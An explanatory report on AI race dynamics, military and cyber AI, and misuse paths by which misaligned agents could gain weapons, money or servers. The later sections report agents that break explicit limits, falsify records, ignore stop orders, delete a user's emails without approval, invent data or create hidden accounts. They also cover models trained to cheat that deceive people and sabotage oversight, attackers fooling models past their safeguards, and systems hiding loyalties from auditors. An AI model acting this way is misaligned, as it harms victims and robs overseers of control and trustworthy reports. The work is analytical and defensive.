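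Even a large penalty that falls only on the careless developer may not deter unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-company game in which unsafe development advances a company by 1.5 steps per round and safe development by 1. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but unsafe choices increase a company's own risk of losing its winnings. For companies that choose either always-safe or always-unsafe development, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that both race if this risk is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, mutual safety and mutual racing are both stable, and above 92% mutual safety is the only equilibrium.

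### When a shared catastrophe fails to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster will not stop the race, however bad the disaster might be, because everyone suffers it no matter who causes it. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks. It models the timing of deployment as a continuous game in which each side fears that the other will go first.

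Suppose a working system is worth 10 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other side. It fails with probability 0.3, and a failure costs each side 1,000. Deploying first is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1,000, or −293, while letting an equally careless rival deploy first is worth −300. Both sides therefore deploy, although each expects a terrible result. If a failure cost only 10, the values would be 4 and −3, which also differ by 7, because the cost of failure cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region widens as the potential catastrophe grows, because the expected value of deploying falls but the decision to deploy stays the same. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or warning shots, will not slow the race, since they do not reduce the reward for winning.

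The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk. If waiting gave the rival time to lower its risk of failure to 0.2, waiting would be worth −200 and clearly better than deploying. Tan justifies the assumption by modelling a race already under way. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, which Tan discusses, states decide whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

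Tan proposes sharing the prize or imposing liability on the careless developer. In the two-player game, the liability would have to be twice the harm to each player, since both suffer it. Tan concedes that nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe, but a developer cannot know in advance that its system would fail so completely, and it might have to pay for a lesser disaster. Liability could work for a company subject to a court, but two rival governments would have no court to enforce it.

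### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The probability of catastrophe is 15% if the eventual winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and the harm from a catastrophe is C. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Racing raises a state's chance of winning. The parameter σ represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

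If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas imply that both states race when C is below about 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races. A smaller prize makes restraint easier, lowering the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9 when W = 0.7. Doubling σ instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less certain to bring victory.

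In this model, a state that "pauses" can still build superintelligence first, but it works more slowly and without risk. It has about an 18% chance of finishing first against an equally capable rival that races. If that chance were zero, a state would not pause alone, however bad a catastrophe would be, which is close to Tan's conclusion. A mutual pause could still be stable, because neither state would face a racing rival.

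The two papers therefore disagree about whether one side's restraint can change what the other side does, or at least how safely it does it. If it can, a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to hold back. If it can't, the catastrophe is equally likely either way, and each side has only the prize to consider. Restraint also becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks and as each side gets better at checking what the other has built. The thresholds are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure W or C, and Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% based on expert surveys.

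### Arguments for and against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) addresses the view that a state should race to build AGI out of self-interest. In its reconstruction, this view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that others are racing or soon will be. The paper expresses the view as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

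Much of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case concerns the harm that racing does, which leads them to lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. A race shortens the time for laws, treaties and institutions to adapt, and advances in machine learning will not produce a treaty between China and the United States. Racing also undermines technical safety research. Tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails them. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level of capability.

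This change alone does not refute the case for racing, because a state still does better by racing whether its rival races (1 rather than 0) or holds back (4 rather than 3). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum alter the dilemma by questioning how much a state gains by winning. A small lead in AI may not bring domination, rivals can steal a model or sabotage its developer, and a leader in a rapid race may lose control of its own system. They therefore lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, which makes it no better than mutual restraint. Mutual racing remains stable, because a state that is certain its rival will race would still do better by racing. They decline to say what a state should do in that case, but they consider such certainty unrealistic and warn that a state that races may convince its rival to do the same.

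Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers for a state that races: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the winning system. They conclude from the third that no state benefits if its rival loses control, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

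The best argument for racing also starts from the danger of losing control. It holds that if a less careful rival would otherwise lead, a careful state makes everyone safer by staying ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, in which the United States builds a healthy lead so that it can give up part of it for safety at the critical moment. The Armstrong model supports this reasoning, since a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead when capabilities are public. Proponents add that alignment researchers need to study the most capable systems.

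The model of Roussel and colleagues can show how much less careful a rival must be for racing to reduce total risk. If one state is moderately ahead (a capability gap of 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before) and both race, the leader wins 88% of the time and the probability of catastrophe is 15%. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, but the probability of catastrophe falls to about 6%, because a leader that pauses is safe whenever it wins. With these chances of winning held fixed, the leader reduces total risk by racing only if the follower's system would cause a catastrophe more than about 51% of the time, compared with 15% for the leader's. If the leader could not win at all after pausing, racing would reduce total risk even if the follower's system were only slightly more dangerous than the leader's.

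The argument holds only if there is evidence that the rival is much more careless or that restraint means certain defeat, and if the leader then uses its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do this, because its government has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and, in their view, has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that China might start a war before the United States got far enough ahead.

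### Race talk and race conduct in 2026

In public, the US government resembles a player who sees a large prize and a small danger. As Rendall and colleagues report, Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in September 2026 he played down calls for a slowdown. His administration has argued against regulating AI by citing the risk of falling behind competitors. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, believe that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and government-founded safety institutes, but the government measures date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the US government's later statements suggest the opposite.

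The administration's conduct fits the race models less well than its rhetoric does. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the loser of the race would lose everything would be unlikely to allow such sales. Evidence about China is also mixed. Rendall and colleagues find little sign in its public statements or behaviour that it is racing to superintelligence, and attribute much of the race narrative to American technology companies that benefit from it. But Roussel and colleagues note that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investments. The two governments may be closer than their rhetoric suggests to the middle range of the moratorium model, where each would hold back if it trusted the other.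 In that range, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race.

Evidence about companies is harder to interpret. OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligent systems in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised. Tan reads the resignations of safety researchers that year as a sign that developers were trading safety for speed. Tan may be right, but a company could make the same cuts to save money even if it had no rivals. To attribute the cuts to rivalry, one would have to know how much testing the company would have done without competitors and which flaws the additional tests would have found. The race models give good reason to think that rivalry raises the probability of deploying a partly misaligned system, but without this information one can't estimate by how much.

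Governments and companies have also tried to agree on restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* applies its race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. Such an accord could lower the risk if the signatories can see what the others are building. If they can see only what the others release, a company could slow its public launches and keep racing internally.

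## Weapons and cyber tools within reach of misaligned systems

A military arms race may put more weapons and networks within reach of a misaligned AI system, as well as hastening its deployment. States are building weapons that take orders from software, connecting them to networks, and developing AI agents that can break into other networks. This weakens a common objection to AI takeover scenarios, which is that software lacks the physical means. According to that objection, people could simply switch off a misaligned system in a data centre, because it cannot load a missile or repair the power lines it depends on.

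A misaligned system might be an offensive agent built by a state. It might instead take over weapons, robots or cyber tools that belong to others, or use tools that have leaked to the public. To do harm in any of these cases, the system must have access to the weapons, robots or tools, be able to use them, and keep operating long enough. People must also fail to stop it in time.

### Offensive agents

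The cyber agent in the naval standoff received its capability and access from the command that built it. The persistence such an agent needs depends on the harm. A single intrusion was enough in the standoff, but to keep a country's power grid down for months, an agent would have to survive repeated attempts to remove it.

Humans may also find it harder to stop an offensive cyber agent than an office assistant. The agent works inside hostile networks, where its operators may have only intermittent contact with it, and it could use the same skills to hide from them as it uses to hide from the enemy. In wartime, its commanders may hesitate to end an operation they think they need.

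Operators can limit the agent to a fixed list of networks, enforce that limit with controls outside the agent, require a person to approve each new target, and make the agent shut down when it loses contact. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Some of these safeguards must be in place before deployment because an agent can do harm during testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

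### Hijacked robots and weapons

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers what could happen if an attacker took over robots that other people own, including drones and self-driving vehicles. It warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary equipped with AI. The possible attackers it names include criminals, organized groups, hostile states and misaligned AGI.

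One of the paper's scenarios is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which hijacked machines strike fuel storage and block the routes into the area. About a million people live or work there, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced many of the technicians. Such an attack would be a severe shock, though not by itself a catastrophe in the strict sense. The paper does not estimate how likely it is.

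To carry out an attack on this scale, a misaligned system would have to find a flaw common to many robots, reach them through a wireless link or a software update, and coordinate them. Whether the attack persists depends partly on the hardware, since a robot with enough onboard computing power to run an advanced AI model can continue after its owner cuts the connection. Human intervention could fail because there are too many robots and AI users, who already far outnumber the US federal government's civilian and military workforce.

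Vermeer and colleagues arrange the safeguards as a pyramid, with safe design at the base, physical and cyber security above it, and law and regulation at the top. Requiring robots to accept updates only through a cable at an authorized charging station would make a mass hijacking harder. An encrypted channel would let authorized people steer a hijacked robot away from danger. They also advise against giving robots more strength, mobility or computing power than their task requires, since a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less damage than a hacked humanoid. But the most capable robots are also the most valuable, so almost any restriction has an economic cost.

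These proposals mostly concern civilian robots. The paper excludes machines that a hostile state builds and sends to war, and its proposed ban on weaponized, generally capable robots applies only to civilian settings. Military robots may be harder to reach than delivery drones, but they already carry weapons, and if a force buys thousands of identical machines, they all share the same flaws. War could also remove two of the barriers to a hijacking, because an army that loses drones to enemy jamming every day has reason to update them in the field and let them operate without a communications link.

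### EternalBlue and leaked tools

The best-known leak of a state's cyber weapon, that of EternalBlue, involved no AI. The tool exploited a flaw in Windows to let an attacker run programs on other people's computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it for more than five years and is said to have warned Microsoft only after learning that it had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April.

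On 12 May, the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts in England, and the risk-modelling company Cyence put the worldwide losses at about $4 billion. The spread slowed within hours because a security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running. On 27 June, NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

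A leak gives attackers access to a cyber tool and reduces the capability they need, since using a published exploit is easier than discovering the flaw. The threat then persists even if any one attacker is stopped, because nobody can recall every copy. People respond largely by installing patches, which they do slowly. The patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits was 59 days old when WannaCry struck and 105 days old when NotPetya did. Patching wasn't a complete defence against NotPetya, which also stole login details and used them to enter computers without the flaw. It would still have spread without EternalBlue, though probably less.

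The precedent shows that a state can lose control of its cyber weapons and that its rivals can turn them against third parties within weeks, but not that a misaligned AI system would do the same. The victims of both attacks also recovered. States can reduce the danger by reporting flaws to software makers sooner and guarding the tools they keep. Once a tool has leaked, the remaining defences are patching promptly and dividing networks so that one infected computer cannot reach all the others.

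A leaked AI model with offensive cyber skills would be harder to neutralize than a single leaked exploit, because it could look for new flaws when people patched the old ones. Thieves might steal such a model, but developers also publish comparable ones as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can't undo the release, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. However, AISI cautions that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

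### What AI systems can do in cyber tests

AISI tests whether AI agents can carry out a whole attack in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

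Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. That range includes operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), which the earlier version didn't reach because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete The Last Ones.

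In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Hardened systems are those to which engineers have added protections and closed off easy ways in. In August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level and was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

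OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two long tests in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. In the first, Astra had the source code of a widely used browser and produced a working attack on it in 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second, Astra started with an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system within 12 hours.

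Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reached a more limited conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The companies may have reached different conclusions because they define "hardened" differently or gave the model different amounts of time and computing power. The difference matters because a misaligned system seeking weapons would presumably have to breach some of the best-protected networks.

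Neither AISI range had active defenders to find and remove intruders, defensive software, or penalties for setting off alarms, and the models began with access to the network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that static ranges offer less and less resistance as agents improve. Because of these omissions, the AISI results are a poor guide to whether a model could keep its access to a defended network. The closest evidence comes from Irregular's narrow evasion tasks, where Astra succeeded 52% of the time and its predecessor 51%, although Astra did better than its predecessor on the other kinds of task.

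The tests can also underestimate what a model could do. AISI limited the computation for each attempt and expects that more would have improved the results. But these tests measure success at attacks that people requested, so even a perfect score would not show that a model would attack anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI treats that as a separate danger, and its safeguards for Astra have to cover both malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes without being asked.

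### Isolation, logistics and defence

Even a system that could break into most connected computers would have difficulty taking over the world's armed forces, because no single network controls their weapons. Countries use different equipment and software, some systems have no outside connection, and nuclear launch procedures require people to receive and carry out an order. Malware can reach isolated systems, as the Stuxnet worm did when it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, but that operation is widely believed to have taken two governments years of work. Weapons also depend on people for fuel, ammunition and repairs, so a hijacked drone fleet could do terrible damage in a day but be useless within a week.

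This argument is strong against a scenario in which an AI system fights humanity alone with captured weapons, but much weaker against scenarios that combine misalignment with conflict, because states at war supply their own logistics. A misaligned system would only need to start the war, widen it or prevent it from ending. The cyber agent in the naval standoff, for example, never controlled a weapon. Risk estimates should therefore give more weight to whether an AI system could mislead people who command armies, and less to whether it could command one itself.

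The same capabilities help defenders. After Astra found flaws in the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and patches, and promptly notified the affected maintainers. As long as open-weight models trail closed ones, defenders with access to the best closed models have some months to find and repair flaws before attackers can use equally capable models without safeguards. But a patch protects only the computers on which someone has installed it, as EternalBlue showed. Military equipment may be especially slow to receive patches if it must pass new tests after every change or is used far from a maintenance base.

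A state that finds a flaw can report it, which protects everyone, or keep it for an attack, which leaves its own citizens exposed as well. The more it fears a rival, the more attractive it becomes to keep the flaw secret. A misaligned system could later exploit the same unrepaired flaw, so it would pose a greater risk than if states reported what they found.

Military competition explains only part of an AI system's offensive power. OpenAI built Astra as a commercial product, and in August the company announced advances in both coding and cybersecurity. A company would have reason to build a model with many of these skills even if all states were at peace. Under the removal test, conflict therefore accounts only for the additional means that rivalry provides, such as secret stockpiles of exploits, agents already inside a rival's networks, and armed robots allowed to act without human approval.

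## How misuse opens the way for misaligned agents

Even without rivalry between states, spies and criminals can also give a misaligned system access to dangerous means. In Shah and colleagues' example, the system looks for a human accomplice. A person could equally act first, for an ordinary motive such as money, without knowing that the system is misaligned.

Suppose an extortion gang uses an AI agent to break into hospital networks. An agent that does only what the gang wants will not destroy the hospitals, because the gang needs them to pay. A partly misaligned agent might do more damage than the gang wants, and by then the gang may have removed the developer's monitoring, the model's safeguards and anyone willing to report a fault. This would be a combined scenario if it ended in a catastrophe that neither an obedient agent working for the gang nor the same misaligned agent working for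 honest users would have caused.

### Running a model out of its developer's sight

The developer of a closed model can see how customers use it and cut them off. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company did this to a group it calls GTG-1002, which had used its Claude model for espionage. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, and notified victims.

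Anthropic could not have banned a thief who was running a stolen copy of Claude on private computers. It also could not have noticed or corrected a fault in that copy, or shut the copy down. The thief might monitor the copy, but would see only one operation, whereas a developer can compare a model's behaviour across many customers. A thief who did find a fault would have little reason to tell anyone.

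Attackers can also keep their prompts private without stealing a model, by running open-weight models themselves. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky installed models on its own computers, where no supplier can read the prompts. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so the main advantage of stealing a closed model is greater capability. It is still conjecture that the loss of monitoring makes misalignment much more dangerous, because that depends on how often developers catch faults that users would miss.

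### Removing safeguards

Attackers often get past a model's safeguards by deceiving the model, without removing the safeguards. The operators of GTG-1002 claimed to work for legitimate security companies and to be testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Il Foglio cites a report by the security company TrendAI that the same lie worked on an agent used by a pro-Chinese group.

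This deception may also make an agent's behaviour harder to predict. A real security test comes with a list of systems that the testers may attack. If attackers invent a test and leave the list vague, the agent has less information when it decides where to stop.

Someone who has a model's weights can instead train it to stop refusing requests. This does not seem to make a model broadly malicious. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that had learned to answer every request. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

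The missing safety training can matter more once a model is trained further. When Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of the o3-mini model for incorrect answers, those without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. When they trained models on written examples instead of using rewards, safety training made little difference.

### Training a model for harmful work

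Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model for one harmful task can change its behaviour on other tasks. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with code containing a security flaw, which the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

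Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment, so Betley and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on whether the assistant's behaviour implies bad intentions.

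In the best-known result, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens characters a language model has already learned to imitate from its original training text. These include villains, so training the model to sabotage code would also make it behave like a villain in other ways. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components with recognizable meanings. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o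 misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open-weight models. Amplifying just one produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

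Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. Wang and colleagues produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made all four tested models less aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

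In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the misalignment appeared late in training. Stopping early avoided it in five of the seven affected runs, after the model had already learned at least 90% of the task. An attacker could also stop early, and would have a reason to because a model that deceives its owner is a poor tool, but they would first have to notice the misalignment.

Measuring emergent misalignment is difficult. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers and got misalignment rates between 3.7% and 12.9%, depending on the AI judge and the scoring threshold. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were then misaligned. Some of the reported effect may therefore come from unusual training data in general. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned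 the finding that a few good examples quickly repair a misaligned model. In their experiments, this recovery largely disappeared once the good and bad answers were about equally long.

Standard tests can also miss misalignment introduced by training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual tests, but 25% of the time when told to format its answers like code. An attacker who mixed training data this way could end up with a model that behaves well in conversation but badly in the work it was trained for.

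None of these experiments recreates the training that a criminal would probably do. The insecure-code data taught the model to harm an unsuspecting user, whereas a criminal wants a model that harms other people on request. Two results suggest that training a model to do this would cause less broad misalignment. The GPT-4o that answered every request was not broadly misaligned, and neither were the models trained on flawed code that users had asked for. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on this code still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled its training.

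The experiments also consist mostly of questions and answers, which are weak evidence of what an agent would do with access to a network. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they studied models trained to cheat on real coding tasks. These models deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, though they were not broadly malicious. It is plausible to extrapolate that harmful training would produce an agent with plans of its own, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.

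### Money, accounts and servers

An agent that steals or spies for weeks needs money, online accounts and rented servers. Criminals have good reason to give it spare accounts and servers under false names, since police and service providers keep shutting them down. The same precautions would protect the agent from anyone else who tried to stop it. If the police arrested the criminals, an obedient agent would finish its task or run out of instructions, but a misaligned one might spend the remaining money to keep itself running.

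Recent incidents show only parts of this scenario. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude created a hidden account on a victim's system so that the attackers could return, and it kept track of its work over several days. Agents also already handle money, and strangers can redirect them. In May 2026, according to Il Foglio, an attacker took about $175,000 through Bankr, an AI assistant that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on command.

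The article also describes a misaligned agent that was hard to stop. In February 2026, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, deleted hundreds of her emails although she had told it to wait for approval. It continued after she sent stop orders from her phone, so she ran to her computer and ended the process there. That worked because she knew which computer it was running on. A criminal's agent might be spread over servers known only to the criminal.

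No agent in these incidents paid its own running costs or kept running for long outside its operator's control. To do that, an agent would have to earn or hoard money and replace any servers it lost. An agent that relies on a closed model also stops when the developer closes the account, so the danger is greatest if the attacker has supplied a private copy of a model.

### Coups with a secretly loyal system

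Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. They point out that even dictators now rely on other people to keep power, but AI systems that surpass top experts in weapons development, strategy and cyber offence could replace those people. Plotters could make the systems loyal to a single leader, possibly through a hidden loyalty that is hard to detect.

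People plotting a coup with an AI system need its loyalty to be exactly right, but they are badly placed to check it. An instruction to serve the leader's interests doesn't settle what the system should do if the leader falls ill, changes plans or gives a self-defeating order. An ordinary developer can look for such gaps by letting many people test the system, but any tester could expose the plot. The plotters would also have to train the system to hide its loyalty from auditors, and a system that can do this might hide a faulty loyalty from them too. If the coup succeeded, they would have sidelined many of the officers and civil servants who might have noticed something wrong.

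A LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters have to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to control it. The comment adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, this would be evidence that alignment was working. Both claims are conjecture, since nobody has observed a coup of this kind.

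Suppose a misaligned AI system helps plotters carry out a coup, then permanently takes power from them. If there had been no plot, other people might have caught the misalignment in time. But without the misalignment, the plotters would have ruled, and if nobody could ever remove them, humanity would still have lost control of its future. Under the removal test, the coup is therefore a combined scenario only if people could have recovered from the plotters' rule.

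Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most advanced ones, and buying AI for critical government systems from several independent providers. These measures should also help against misalignment, because they bring in people who could notice it.

### How far the agents chose their own targets

In GTG-1002, human operators chose roughly 30 organizations to attack, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen login details to go deeper, and which data to take. Within a network, Claude largely worked out for itself which systems to enter.

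Those choices served the operators' purpose, so they show misuse and delegation but not that Claude had a purpose of its own. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work, but this hindered the attackers and looks more like error than a sign of a separate purpose. Human approval may also have been a weaker check than it seems. In one example from Anthropic's report, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work.

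The agents that attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026 apparently had more freedom. The Israeli security company Dream published its findings in August. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised 85 government accounts, extracted more than 2,500 personnel records, and moved into connected organizations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. According to AI Central, up to eight agents worked in parallel, and the system expanded to these organizations autonomously after it breached its primary targets.

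Taiwan's digital ministry found that a cyberattack on Taiwanese government websites combined manual operations with attacks assisted by AI agents, according to Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month* (2026). SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes minimal human steering, but "fully autonomous" is probably too strong. The attackers' identity is uncertain. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* describes a Chinese-language operator but notes that Dream named no specific group, and Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the ministry did not disclose where the attacks came from.

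The agents may have exceeded their scope, meaning they acted on targets or used means that the operators did not authorize, when they moved into the nuclear safety agency. That depends on their instructions, which AI Central's account does not include. The agents obeyed if the operators asked for everything reachable from the first government portal, but the energy companies were outside the task if the operators wanted only personnel records. The operators also had four days to call the agents off, and if they saw the new targets and let the agents continue, they accepted those targets. The simpler explanation is that the agents obeyed a broad instruction.

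Il Foglio describes a clearer change of target in a session observed by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. After a model failed to exploit one flaw, it rated the target as low-value and looked for a better one, although no human had asked it to. Even then, the model may have been sensibly pursuing a loosely worded goal. Stronger evidence of misalignment would be a log of an agent breaking an explicit limit, hiding its actions from its operators or continuing after they told it to stop.

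## State cyber and military agents that exceed their orders

Logs from tests that AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in 2026 show agents breaking explicit limits and falsifying records. States do not publish logs of their operations against rivals, so these tests and older accidents with simpler machines are the best available guides to how a state's agent would behave.

### Why an agent might go beyond its orders

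The cyber agent in the naval standoff had orders to map supply networks, but it entered a radar network when a firewall blocked its way. Its training could explain this. If engineers rewarded it for every supply system it mapped, it would have received the same reward for a detour through a neighbouring network as for the permitted route, unless someone noticed. It could therefore have learned to ignore limits that nobody checked.

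The limits of an order may also be unclear, because a commander approves a list of targets before the operation but the agent discovers most of the networks during it. A fuel contractor might serve naval bases and civilian airports from the same server, and the commander may not have specified whether that server is a permitted target. Connections between networks add to the problem, since a password from a supply depot may also work at a ministry, and malicious code hidden in a supplier's software update can reach customers in dozens of countries.

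An agent inside a network with no outside link can't ask its operators about unclear cases or learn that its government has agreed to a ceasefire. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it stops or continues when it loses contact, and military commanders who expect jamming will be tempted to let it continue.

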